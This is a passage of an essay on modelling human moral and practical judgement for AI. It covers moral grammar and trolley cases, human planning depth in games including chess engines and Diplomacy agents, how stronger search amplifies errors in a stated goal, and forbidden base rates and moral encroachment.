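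John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, turned the comparison into a research programme in cognitive science, set out in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). Mikhail proposes that people have an unconscious moral grammar. When they hear about an action, they work out a structure for it, somewhat as they do for a sentence. The structure separates the agent's goal, the means and the side effects. Rules then apply to the structure. One forbids intentional battery, meaning harmful contact without consent. Another is a version of the principle of double effect, which can permit an action with a bad side effect if the good outweighs the harm and there is no better alternative, but doesn't permit using the harm as a means.

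The main evidence comes from trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Both actions save five people and kill one. Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues put such cases to thousands of website visitors and reported in 2007 that about 85% thought it permissible to turn the trolley, but only about 12% thought it permissible to push the man. Most people couldn't give a reason that accounted for the difference, much as speakers can't state the rules of their syntax.

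Pushing a man is also more violent than pulling a lever, so the researchers used two further cases in which the agent only throws a switch. In both, the side track loops back towards the five. In one, the body of a man on the loop stops the trolley, so his death is part of the means. In the other, a heavy object stops the trolley and a man is standing in front of it, so his death is a side effect. About 56% of participants permitted throwing the switch in the first case and 72% in the second. The gap is in the direction Mikhail's rule predicts, but it is only 16 percentage points, compared with 73 between the lever and the footbridge. The distinction between means and side effects may therefore be a fairly small part of what people respond to.

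### A theory that can correct its own evidence

If Mikhail's moral grammar were complete and correct, an AI running it could usefully predict which actions people would call wrong, such as pushing someone off a footbridge. Whether the AI would act as people endorse depends on whether moral judgements have the same authority over a moral theory as speakers' judgements have over a grammar.

In a 1973 review of Rawls, Thomas Nagel argued that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but that something ordinary people agree in condemning may not be wrong. If every speaker of a language puts the verb last, there is no further question of whether they should. But if every member of a society calmly judged slavery acceptable, with nothing to gain from it, they would still be mistaken, even though their judgments would be perfectly good data for describing the moral rules they follow.

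The contrast is less clean than this suggests, because linguists do overrule speakers. They call the sentence about the nurse ungrammatical even though readers accept it. But they are relying on the speakers' own judgment, since a reader who looks for the nurse's verb and finds none will agree with them. The correction removes a lapse without changing the speaker's language.

Moral correction can go further. In the same section, Rawls observed that people might want to change their considered judgements once they saw the principles behind them, even if the principles fitted those judgements perfectly. He thought that learning a linguistic theory might also shift someone's sense of grammar, but didn't expect the change to be substantial. The process of adjusting judgements and principles to each other, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium, therefore has no fixed set of judgements that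 the principles must fit.

Philosophers have revised their judgements about the trolley cases in just this way, and in opposite directions. Peter Singer argued in 2005 that the reluctance to push the man is an evolved response that deserves no weight, and that the reasons for turning the trolley also support pushing him. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had helped make the problem famous, decided in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley either, because people who wouldn't give up their own life to save the five may not give up someone else's. Neither was correcting a mistake caused by forgetting a detail of the story or lacking time to think.

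An AI following a moral grammar that correctly described Singer's and Thomson's initial judgements would have turned the trolley but not pushed the man off the footbridge. Each of them later came to reject one of those two choices. Singer and Thomson are unusually reflective, though, and most of the public may be content to treat the two cases differently.

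## Does search without limits keep what human planners care about?

People plan by considering a few short sequences of actions, while an ideal planner would consider every possible sequence. They should welcome a machine whose extra search only catches their mistakes. But people also drop some options because they dislike them, and a planner without limits would not stop for that reason.

### How far ahead people look

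On an unfamiliar problem, people seem to look about one step ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put together 121 board games, mostly variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and ways to win. They asked 238 people to estimate, from the rules alone, how likely each game was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win. The model that best fitted these estimates looks one move ahead and simulates about six games. It accounted for 81% of the variation between games, nearly all any model could explain given the noise in people's answers. A model that searched about five moves ahead and judged positions more expertly came closer to perfect play but accounted for only 65%.

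People plan further ahead with practice. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The model of a player behind this work, as Kuperwajs and colleagues describe it, scores a position by counting useful patterns, extends the most promising line of play, and prunes weak branches, meaning that it stops considering them. It also leaves out some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. When the researchers fitted the model to people's moves, they found that stronger players searched deeper and overlooked fewer patterns. This bears on an old dispute that Gobet and Waters (2023) describe in *Searching for answers*, over whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead.

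A shallow plan is sometimes all a problem needs. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in puzzles that needed plans of one to eight steps, and the depth that best explained their first plans usually matched what the puzzle needed. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that online chess players spend longer on positions where more thought would improve the move, and that stronger players do this more.

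People also save effort by relying on habit. They value an action by how well it has turned out before, so they don't have to work out where it leads this time. One model in the review, called plan-until-habit, combines planning with habit. It searches a few steps ahead and then uses remembered values for everything beyond that. This is quick, but the remembered values can be out of date.

### Branches that begin with a loss

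In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested what people do when a good path starts badly. Forty-six volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a known amount. The volunteers had to choose the sequence of two to eight moves that would earn the most in total. Some moves carried a large loss (70, 100 or 140, depending on the group) but could lead to the largest win, 140.

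In the group with losses of 140, ignoring everything beyond a large loss did not worsen the best result people could reach, because some equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other two groups it did, most of all in the group with losses of 70. People in all three groups pruned after large losses anyway, and the researchers found no sign that they did it less where it worsened results more. In the fitted model, 40 of the 46 participants were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than after other moves.

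Hating losses could also make someone behave like this without pruning, but Huys and colleagues found that allowing for pruning improved their model's fit even when the model also let people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They estimated that losses weighed only about 1.4 times as much as gains. Consider a path that loses 100 and then wins 140. A planner who stops at the loss values it at −100, while one who looks to the end values it at +40. For the second planner to dislike the path as much as the first, the loss would have to feel like 240. At a factor of 1.4 it feels like 140, so the path comes out at zero and the planner should be indifferent to it.

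In this task, pruning looks mostly like a performance limit. People in the group with losses of 70 were willing to go through an early loss in a three-move problem, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. A settled objection to the loss would presumably have applied in both. The paper shows that a constant tendency to prune can produce this pattern, so people needn't have pruned more because the problem was harder. A direct check would be to show people the whole tree with the totals written in. Most would probably choose the path with the highest total, even if it included a large loss.

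The same goes for people's habit of moving to a box that had often led to the largest win. With one move left, going there could no longer lead to that win and lost 20, while the alternative gained 20. People still moved there on about 40% of such trials, a choice that probably none of them would defend.

Outside the laboratory, a person may refuse to take a branch that begins badly. Suppose someone short of rent thinks about overtime, a loan and selling the car, but never about taking the money from their grandmother's purse. In a model of planning, this could count as pruning, since the first step is bad and the person doesn't go on to work out the benefits. But they wouldn't want a planning program to point out how much was in the purse.

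*Models of morality* applies the same mechanisms (tree search, remembered values and reflexive avoidance) to moral judgement. On this account, pushing a man off a footbridge seems wrong partly because pushing people has gone badly in the past, regardless of what it would lead to this time. A planner that kept searching past the push would find that five people survive. Peter Singer thinks the reluctance to push deserves no weight, and if he is right, more search corrects a mistake. But many people would still be reluctant after seeing the whole tree, and for them the extra search adds nothing they hadn't already considered.

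A person may not take a branch of a plan because they overlooked where it leads or because they refuse to take it. Their behaviour is the same either way, so to find out which it was, someone has to show them what lies beyond the first step and ask. A planner that searches every branch and has only final outcomes in its goal corrects the oversight but also overrides the refusal.

### Human moves and winning moves

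Chess engines have been far stronger than people for about twenty years, and many let users limit how far ahead the engine searches. If human players were just ideal planners who looked fewer moves ahead, an engine with a limited search should play like a person.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, using chess games from Lichess. They took 10,000 games from each of nine skill bands, with ratings from 1100 to 1900, and counted how often an engine picked the move the human had played. Fifteen versions of the engine Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33% and 41% of moves. Deeper versions generally predicted moves better than shallower versions did, even for weak players, though the deeper versions played far better than those players. Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, matched at most 46%.

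The researchers then trained a network like Leela's on human games, using 12 million games for each rating band, to predict the most likely human move without any search. This system, Maia, correctly predicted up to 52.9% of moves. Each version was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. Adding a small amount of search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Later systems have improved on Maia with little or no help from search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves without search, on a test where the original Maia predicts 51.6%. The previous best system, Allie, predicted 55.9% with search and 55.7% without it.

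Search matters much more for the best players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) had Stockfish evaluate the sixteen moves that Maia-3 ranked most likely, then trained a small model to adjust Maia-3's predictions using those evaluations. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 62.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, and from 61.1% to 68.4% for those above 3000. A description of each player's style contributed a little to both gains. The improvement was clearest where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it, which suggests that these players had worked out the flaw. The moves of less limited players therefore look more like the result of a search, as a competence model of chess would lead us to expect.

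These figures don't measure endorsement. Maia is better than Leela at predicting blunders, but a player who blunders would usually want to take the move back. An assistant that reproduced the blunder would be like the machine that writes 183 at the foot of the column. Players mostly want to win, and someone who can follow why Stockfish's move wins has little reason to object to it. Human and engine moves in chess therefore differ mostly because of skill, and the premise that people still endorse the model's choices when human limits are removed from it holds up fairly well.

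### Diplomacy without human data

In chess, a planner can use minimax, which guards against every reply, so it doesn't need to know how people play. It does need to know this in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and a player wins by holding 18. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and players almost have to cooperate to make progress, though only one can win outright. In the no-press version researchers used, players can't talk, so they show their intentions only through their moves.

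Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by having it play against itself. They first tried the method on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. In 26 games against top players, DORA averaged 78% of the points, after a correction for luck. In this version, removing both human limits and human examples produced the strong play that a player would want.

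In the seven-player game, a player as good as the others should average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, averaged 11.0%, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs averaged only 1.1%. DORA had evidently learned a way of playing that worked well among its own copies and that outsiders couldn't take part in. Even DORAs from two separate training runs did badly against each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%.

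The rules for supporting an attack help explain this. Support works only if it exactly matches the order it supports. Two allies can succeed with either one attacking, as long as both expect the same one to attack. Self-play can settle on any such convention, but people use only some of them. More search doesn't reveal which ones people use, because each convention works well among players who share it.

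DORA later played against people in a tournament reported in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, with one AI agent and six people in each game. DORA's average score was 13%, which ranked it 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Three experts reviewed its games without knowing which agent they were watching, and one wrote that it "doesn't seem to understand or account for vindictiveness". As Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack.

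### Search held near human play

Researchers found a way to combine the two approaches. They first train a model to imitate people, which gives each possible move a a human frequency τ(a). They then let a search estimate the value Q(a) of each move, and choose the probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

The first sum is the average value of the agent's moves. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's play from human play. The number λ sets the price of departing from it. Setting the derivative for each move to zero, with the probabilities still adding up to one, gives a simple rule:

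π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

When λ is very large, the agent just copies people. When λ is close to zero, it takes the move with the highest value and ignores how often people play it.

Suppose that in some position people keep an alliance 90% of the time and betray their ally 10% of the time. The search assigns a value of 1.0 to keeping the alliance and 1.5 to betrayal. At λ = 1, keeping the alliance gets a score of 0.9 × e^1.0, or about 2.45, and betrayal gets 0.1 × e^1.5, or about 0.45. The chance of betrayal is 0.45 out of 2.90, or about 15.5%. At λ = 0.1, the exponents become 10 and 15, and the chance of betrayal rises to about 94.3%. The human frequencies and the search's values are the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from giving those values more weight.

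Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that moderately restrained search can make play both stronger and more human-like. In chess, they added search to Maia but kept it close to Maia's own predictions. Accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, whereas Maia's developers had found that search reduced accuracy. When the search was restrained too little, accuracy fell to 52.4%. In Diplomacy, an agent with λ = 0.1 predicted people's orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

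In the 2022 tournament, two agents called Diplodocus, trained with this kind of search, averaged 27% and 26%, about twice DORA's score. The margins of error were wide, and the authors don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best people. All three experts said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus, though they disagreed about which version and about how well each one cooperated. Their choice is closer to endorsement than a score is, but three experts are a very small sample.

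Diplodocus mainly kept its model of the other players close to human play, and constrained its own moves much less. After the first turn, it chose them with λ, the weight on matching human play, set to 0.0001, on a scale where a whole game is worth at most 1. At that setting, an advantage of one thousandth of a game outweighs a human preference of 20,000 to one. It assumed the other players' λ could be as high as 0.1, and it had learned the values of positions by playing against players like that. Diplodocus therefore needed to predict how people play, but could then search for a higher score almost without restriction.

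### A goal with something missing

The alliance example also shows what happens when the player wants something besides a high score. Suppose keeping their word is worth 0.8 to the player. Keeping the alliance is then worth 1.8 to them, and betrayal is still worth 1.5. The search still uses 1.0 and 1.5, because it counts only the score.

| Setting | Chance of betrayal | Average score | Average value to the player |
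|---|---|---|---|
| Copying people | 10% | 1.05 | 1.77 |
| λ = 1 | 15.5% | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| λ = 0.1 | 94.3% | 1.47 | 1.52 |

From top to bottom, the score rises while the player gets less of what they want, so anyone watching only the score would think the agent was improving.

The rule explains why, since it multiplies the human odds of one move against another by exp(difference in value/λ). Any error in the difference is therefore also divided by λ. Leaving out the 0.8 multiplies the odds of betrayal by e^0.8, or about 2.2, when λ = 1, and by e^8, or nearly 3,000, when optimization is stronger, at λ = 0.1.

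A wider search also makes this worse by considering more options. Someone who wants the cheapest flight to Lisbon and looks at five fares will probably get a tolerable flight. A program that checks every combination of airlines may find one that saves four euros but adds a nineteen-hour layover, because the goal of "cheapest" doesn't include waiting time. The traveller never had to mention waiting before, because their own search was too short to find such a bad flight.

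Human frequencies protect against this to some extent. If people keep their alliances nine times in ten, part of the reason may be that they value their word, and an agent that stays near their behaviour will often keep its word too, even though no one included that in its goal. But the frequency alone isn't enough to tell why people keep alliances, and they might also do so because they fear revenge or don't notice the chance to betray. Staying near human play preserves both the loyalty and the failure to notice, so it is a cautious way to use a competence model, but it brings back some of the limits the model was supposed to leave out. It also gives little guidance in situations that no human has faced.

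### Is the goal to blame?

A defender of the idealization can reply that the fault is in the goal, not the search, because any competent method pursuing the wrong goal will do harm. The arithmetic supports this. If the search uses the correct values of 1.8 and 1.5, the chance of betrayal falls from the human rate of 10% to about 7.6% at λ = 1, and to about 0.6% with more search, at λ = 0.1.

This reply is correct, but it makes the premise about limits depend on the premise about the goal. Whoever removes the limits has to specify the goal more accurately than before. At λ = 1, an error of 0.8 left the player 0.02 worse off than copying people would have, which they might never notice, but at λ = 0.1 the same error left them 0.25 worse off. This is a small worry in chess, because the rules define winning. No rules define the rest of what people want, and if Eliezer Yudkowsky is right that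 a moral question contains perhaps a thousand things nobody can write down, any goal a designer states will leave some of them out.

DORA did badly because it was wrong about the other players, not because its goal was missing a value. Its goal was the score, which was officially every player's goal. The Diplomacy results neither confirm nor refute the claim that stronger search magnifies errors in a goal. The evidence for that claim here is mathematical.

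The expert's remark about vindictiveness does point to a value outside the score, though the vindictive players were DORA's opponents. A player who attacks out of revenge may give up points to do it. If that player handed the game to an agent that searched without limits for the highest score, the agent would drop the revenge whenever it didn't help the score. Some players would be relieved that the agent had overruled their temper, while others would say that punishing a traitor was worth the lost points and that the agent hadn't pursued what they wanted. We can't tell from a record of moves and scores which reaction a player would have.

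Games are also a low-stakes test of an agent's values. Betrayal is a legitimate move in Diplomacy, and the players in the tournament were anonymous and didn't have to face the people they had attacked afterwards. The organizers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion, so losing cost them no money. Even in games, people care about things besides winning. When Collins and colleagues asked another 246 people how much fun each of the 121 games would be, the favourite was a game on a 5 by 5 board in which the first player to get three in a row loses.

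## Do people want reasoning to follow Bayes' rule everywhere?

Most patients would want their doctor to follow Bayes' rule when explaining a test result, but many people object when someone uses the same rule to guess a stranger's job from their sex or race.

### A positive test for a rare disease

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test always detects it, but comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone without symptoms tests positive. In 1978, Ward Casscells and two colleagues gave a version of this problem to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals. The most common answer was that the person had a 95% chance of being ill. The right answer is about 2%, and only 11 of the 60 gave it.

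Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, so only about one in 51 people who test positive has the disease. People who answer 95% ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

Answering 95% is a mistake, like forgetting to carry a digit in addition. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found in 1996 that 12% of students solved the original problem, but 76% of a second group solved a version that used counts of people, without being taught any probability. Patients also have good reason to accept the correction, since they want to know whether they are ill, and a doctor who believes 95% may recommend a treatment they don't need.

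### Statistics that people refuse to use

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) introduced the term "forbidden base rates" for statistics that a committed Bayesian would use without hesitation but that deeply offend a religious or political community. In one experiment, 199 undergraduates read about an insurance executive deciding where to sell home insurance. Fire or break-ins damaged 10% of houses each year in three towns and under 1% in three others. Some students also learned that the high-risk towns were 85% Black and the low-risk towns were 85% white.

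The researchers used a questionnaire about race to classify the students as liberals, moderates or conservatives. Liberals who knew about the racial mix gave an average of 6.6 out of 9 when asked whether the executive should charge the same price everywhere. The next highest group average was 4.9. These liberals were no more likely than other students to doubt the figures or to think equal prices would make more money. They thought the company shouldn't use the figures even if they were true.

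In a second experiment, 330 people played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio. The yearly chance of a fire was 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 or 1 in 100, depending on the neighbourhood. To make a fair profit, the company had to charge either $100, $200 or $1,000 according to the risk, or $430 everywhere. After quoting a price to a homeowner in the riskiest area, some participants learned that 70% of its residents were Black, compared with 10% in the safest area. When allowed to change their quotes, 27 of 52 liberals lowered them, along with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals lowered their quotes by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22.

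The liberals who lowered their price had already seen the 1 in 100 chance of a fire, and the racial mix of the neighbourhood didn't change it. They lowered the price because they decided that this homeowner shouldn't have to pay for that risk, not because they neglected the base rate. Nearly half of the liberals disagreed, as did almost all of the conservatives, so there may be no single answer to what people endorse here.

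### The same inference from someone else

Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, studied judgments about whether a man or a woman is more likely to be a doctor when both have performed surgery. By Bayes' rule it is the man, because most doctors in the United States were men and nurses also perform some minor surgery.

The difference shrinks as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose one of the two is a doctor and the other a nurse, with a 70% chance beforehand that the doctor is the man, and that doctors are ten times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery. If the man performed surgery, the odds that he is the doctor are 7/3 × 10, or about 23 to 1, which is 96%. If the woman did, her odds are 3/7 × 10, or about 4.3 to 1, which is 81%. If only doctors ever performed surgery, both figures would be 100%.

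In the first study, 93% of 199 participants said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. They then rated someone who had said the man was more likely. This person averaged 2.28 on a seven-point scale that combined how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement was. In another study, 402 people could share 30 cents with a person who had given one of the two answers. They gave an average of 4 cents to someone who said the man was more likely and 10 cents to someone who said the chances were equal.

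Other participants estimated for themselves how likely each person was to be the doctor, how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, and how likely the man or the woman was to be the doctor once they learned that he or she had performed surgery. The researchers could then compare each final answer with the one Bayes' rule gives for that participant's own estimates. In a later study, participants answered the same questions about a pilot and someone who had spoken to air traffic control.

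| | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, by Bayes' rule | 87.7% | 72.2% | 15.5 points |
| Doctor, participants' answer | 86.4% | 78.0% | 8.4 points |
| Pilot, by Bayes' rule | 94.0% | 63.1% | 30.9 points |
| Pilot, participants' answer | 89.7% | 67.8% | 21.9 points |

Cao and colleagues stress that the answers are close to Bayes' rule. But in both cases the gap between the sexes was smaller than participants' own estimates implied, so participants may have leaned a little towards equality.

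The 348 people in the pilot study then answered the original question about surgery, and 79% said that the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. On average, they rated the person who favoured the man 3.29, below the midpoint of 4. A replication with only 36 participants found the same pattern. The apparent hypocrisy may have arisen because each participant had earlier considered only one case, either that the man had spoken to air traffic control or that the woman had, whereas the question about surgery put two such cases side by side.

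The critics may themselves have been following Bayes' rule. Both a sexist and a feminist statistician might say that the man is more likely to be a doctor, and participants may have thought the speaker was more likely to be a sexist. Cao and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it. Participants' objections also depended on the job. Their ratings were close to neutral for the statement that a man who carved up a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who did the same, although men make up a similar share of butchers and doctors.

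### Would people drop the objection?

If the objection is just an inconsistency, people should want to give it up once they notice it. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) tested something close to this. In it, 1,070 people read about one of two real studies of restaurant tipping in Houston. The methods were very similar, but one study found that white customers left larger tips than non-white customers and the other found no difference. People who knew the results of the first study rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7, while people who knew only its methods and aims rated it 3.84. Knowing the results of the second study did not affect its ratings.

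The people who had read about the racial difference were also the most likely to say that concern about disrespect had influenced them. Of all participants, 74% thought this concern had influenced them by the right amount.

In another experiment, 700 people each read one of two studies. Of those who read that Black customers tipped less, 53% accepted the finding, while 70% of those who read that there was no difference accepted it. Participants' priors don't explain this gap. Someone with strong earlier evidence of equal tipping could reject the first finding and still follow Bayes' rule, but these participants' guesses beforehand had leaned slightly towards a difference.

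A third of a point on a quality scale is a small effect, and a question about bias a few minutes later doesn't prompt much reflection. Still, these people noticed that a moral concern had affected their reasoning, and most were content with it. A doctor who noticed that they had ignored the base rate of a disease would probably not think they had been right to ignore it. According to *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning*, people apply a similar standard to others, demanding more evidence for morally risky beliefs than for morally beneficial ones.

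Some objections may be less stable. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) describes research on people who were outraged at trading something sacred for money, but who often accepted the trade once someone redescribed it as routine or tragic. If objections to base rates work the same way, better wording might remove some of them, though it wouldn't be clear whether people had reconsidered or merely stopped noticing what bothered them.

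### The coat at the Cosmos Club

Perhaps people object only to how someone uses the inference. The insurance experiments fit this explanation, since the liberals accepted the risk figures but rejected the prices.

Philosophers often discuss this question using a true story. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party at the Cosmos Club in Washington to celebrate receiving the Presidential Medal of Freedom when a woman took him for staff because he was Black and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the members were white and nearly all the staff were Black, so the statistics seemed to support her guess.

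In *Morality Does Not Encroach*, Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) change the story to separate the belief from the behaviour. Sally, a union organizer, belongs to the same ethnic group as most of the staff at a similar club. She assumes that Jim, who is also from that group, works there, and introduces herself in the hope of unionizing the staff. Jim is in fact an eminent scholar and a member of the club. Sally makes the same inference as the woman at the Cosmos Club, but it is far from clear that she has wronged Jim. Much of the wrong in the original case seems to have been the woman's rude demand, which would also have been rude to a waiter.

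But sometimes the belief itself seems to hurt. Enoch and Spectre give an example in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. You have stopped drinking, and a colleague spills wine on your sleeve. When you get home, your partner smells it and believes that you are drinking again. You may feel that your partner owes you an apology, even if they say and do nothing about it. Enoch and Spectre don't think that beliefs themselves wrong anyone. *Doxastic Morality* is more moderate. It accepts that such cases contain a real insight but doubts that any moral rules apply directly to beliefs.

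### Can moral stakes change what is rational to believe?

On the traditional view, whether a belief is rational depends only on things that bear on its truth, such as evidence. Fritz and Jackson (2020), in *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment*, call this view purism. Defenders of moral encroachment hold that moral considerations can also matter. On a moderate version, the relevant moral considerations concern the action at stake. If the evidence makes a passenger ship only 85% likely to be seaworthy, its builder may not be entitled to believe the ship is seaworthy, because lives depend on it.

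In *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), Rima Basu defends the radical version, on which a belief can need more evidence because holding it would itself wrong someone. Basu and Mark Schroeder have argued that if your partner apologized for thinking you had relapsed, but added that the belief was perfectly reasonable, it wouldn't be much of an apology. They conclude that a belief that wrongs someone can't be fully rational. Sarah Moss argued in 2018 that people often have a moral duty to keep in mind that an individual may be an exception to a statistic. If so, the statistic alone can't give them knowledge about that individual.

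Marušić and White (2018), in *How can beliefs wrong?*, set out the standard objection that a moral reason not to believe something doesn't seem to bear on whether it is true. Goodsell and Hawthorne imagine an evil psychologist who has rigged a nuclear bomb to explode if you come to believe that the psychologist owns an even number of cars. You have an excellent reason to avoid the belief, but that reason isn't evidence about the cars. In *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind*, Fritz says that people who defend moral reasons against belief need to explain how those reasons differ from a bribe.

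Whether moral encroachment conflicts with Bayes' rule depends largely on whether it affects credences, or degrees of confidence. If it affects only outright belief, the woman at the club could be 95% confident that Franklin was staff without believing it, and still follow the rule exactly. But Fritz and Jackson argue that the main reasons for thinking that beliefs can wrong people apply equally to credences. Indeed, the example Gardiner discusses in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* is the belief that a woman at a firm is *probably* an administrative assistant.

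Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that if moral considerations change credences, they conflict with probability theory. For example, suppose a visitor knows that 95 of the 100 Black men at a club are staff, but not which ones. Out of respect, she lowers her credence that each man is staff to 50%. These credences imply that she should expect 50 of the men to be staff, although she knows that 95 are. To fit what she knows, her credences have to average 95%.

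### Twenty-five prisoners

The law has a similar puzzle. Bolinger (2020) connects racial profiling with what lawyers call naked statistical evidence, which can make a claim very probable without seeming to justify believing it. In a well-known case devised by Charles Nesson in 1979, 25 prisoners are in a yard when 24 of them kill a guard and the other hides. Nobody can tell which prisoner hid, so the chance that any given prisoner is guilty is 96%.

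Most people who consider the case don't think a court should convict on the 96% figure alone, though it might convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right less often than that. If the figure were enough, the court could convict all 25 prisoners, knowing that one was innocent. Laurence Tribe argued in 1971 that evidence of this kind is incompatible with treating defendants as individuals.

Another reason not to convict is deterrence. If prisoners know that a court will convict everyone who was in the yard, they gain nothing by staying out of an attack. A judge who weighs the consequences of a verdict could consider this without disputing the 96%. But many people would probably still hesitate to convict even if no future prisoner would hear of the verdict, so deterrence may not fully explain their reluctance.

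### What Bayes' rule leaves open

Bayes' rule is a way to revise a probability, but someone has to supply the starting probability, or prior. Suppose another patient takes the test for the rare disease, and their symptoms already suggest a 30% chance of having it. A positive result is 20 times as likely in someone who has the disease as in someone who doesn't, so it raises the odds to 3/7 × 20, or about 8.6 to 1. That is a 90% chance of disease, while the same result gave the patient without symptoms a 2% chance.

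Two people can also start with different priors for the same claim. Suppose a study's results are three times as likely if two groups tip differently than if they tip the same. A reader who started out thinking there was a 10% chance of a difference should now think there is a 25% chance, and one who started at 50% should move to 75%. If they agree on how to read the evidence, enough good studies will usually bring them together, unless one of them started at zero, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

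Someone also has to choose the hypotheses. An insurer that considers only a house's neighbourhood will never find out that the house has new wiring.

At the Cosmos Club, a more careful Bayesian might have avoided the mistake, because Franklin wasn't wearing a staff uniform. Suppose that 95% of the Black men at the club were staff (odds of 19 to 1), and that guests and members were 50 times as likely as staff to be out of uniform. The odds that Franklin was staff then fall to 19 to 50, a probability of about 28%. In some cases a specific fact makes the group statistic irrelevant, but *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgements via base rate intrusion* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2017) reports that people let the statistic influence them anyway. People who object to stereotyping in such cases are asking for better Bayesian reasoning.

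### What a utility function could restore

Even two people with the same credence can behave differently, because Bayes' rule doesn't say what to do with the result. Suppose that both are 95% confident that a man is staff. Handing him a coat saves one unit of trouble if he is, but insults him if he isn't. If the insult counts as 10 units, the expected gain is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45, so a person who weighs it that way hands over the coat. If it counts as 50, the expected result is a loss of 1.55, and the person asks where the cloakroom is instead. (Someone who was less confident might ask too, so the question alone doesn't reveal the reason.)

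A reasoner that had only Bayes' rule would therefore have no reason to ask first out of tact, to charge the same price across neighbourhoods, or to refuse to convict a prisoner on a 96% chance of guilt. A suitable utility function could restore all three behaviours without changing any probabilities. An insurer could agree that the risk is 1 in 100 and still charge $430, because it gives weight to the burden on people who have already suffered discrimination. It would then have to decide how much extra a household in the safest area should pay, and the liberals and conservatives in the experiment would give different answers.

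A fixed penalty may also be the wrong approach. If the visitor becomes 99.9% confident that the man is staff, even a penalty of 50 for insulting him won't stop her from handing him the coat. Some people would accept this, but others think that no level of confidence can justify treating a stranger as staff because of his race. To satisfy them, the utility function has to count the unequal treatment itself as bad, whatever happens afterwards. A utility function can do this, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine which kinds of treatment it should count.

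A change in behaviour can sometimes satisfy people without settling how they weigh these things. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". Cao and colleagues noted that Google's translation program turned a Turkish sentence about a doctor into "He is a doctor" and one about a nurse into "She is a nurse". Google later began offering both translations, which didn't require assuming that half of all nurses were men.

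The person with wine on their sleeve is harder to satisfy, because they want their partner not to suspect them. A utility function can stop the partner from accusing them or searching the cupboards. But if the smell is more likely when the person has relapsed than when they haven't, a partner who follows Bayes' rule has to become more suspicious on noticing it. A partner who cared enough about not being suspicious might have a reason to avoid smelling the sleeve, but after smelling it, they could keep their old credence in a relapse only by breaking the rule.

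The prior can help you, though. If months of sobriety have lowered your partner's estimate of a relapse that evening to 1%, and the smell is 20 times as likely after a relapse as without one, the new estimate is about 17%. Your partner might worry, but wouldn't believe that you were drinking again.

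## Does a rational analysis of a behaviour show what the reasoner wants?

Bayes' rule can't guide action without a utility function, and people's behaviour is an obvious place to look for one. Psychologists already connect behaviour with goals through rational analysis, which explains a behaviour as the best way to reach an assumed goal in an assumed environment. But the assumed goal is often not what the person wants, because the theorist chooses it before the analysis starts, and another goal may fit the same behaviour. If the assumed goal were what the person wanted, a good rational analysis would give an AI the most important part of its competence model.

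### Anderson's six steps

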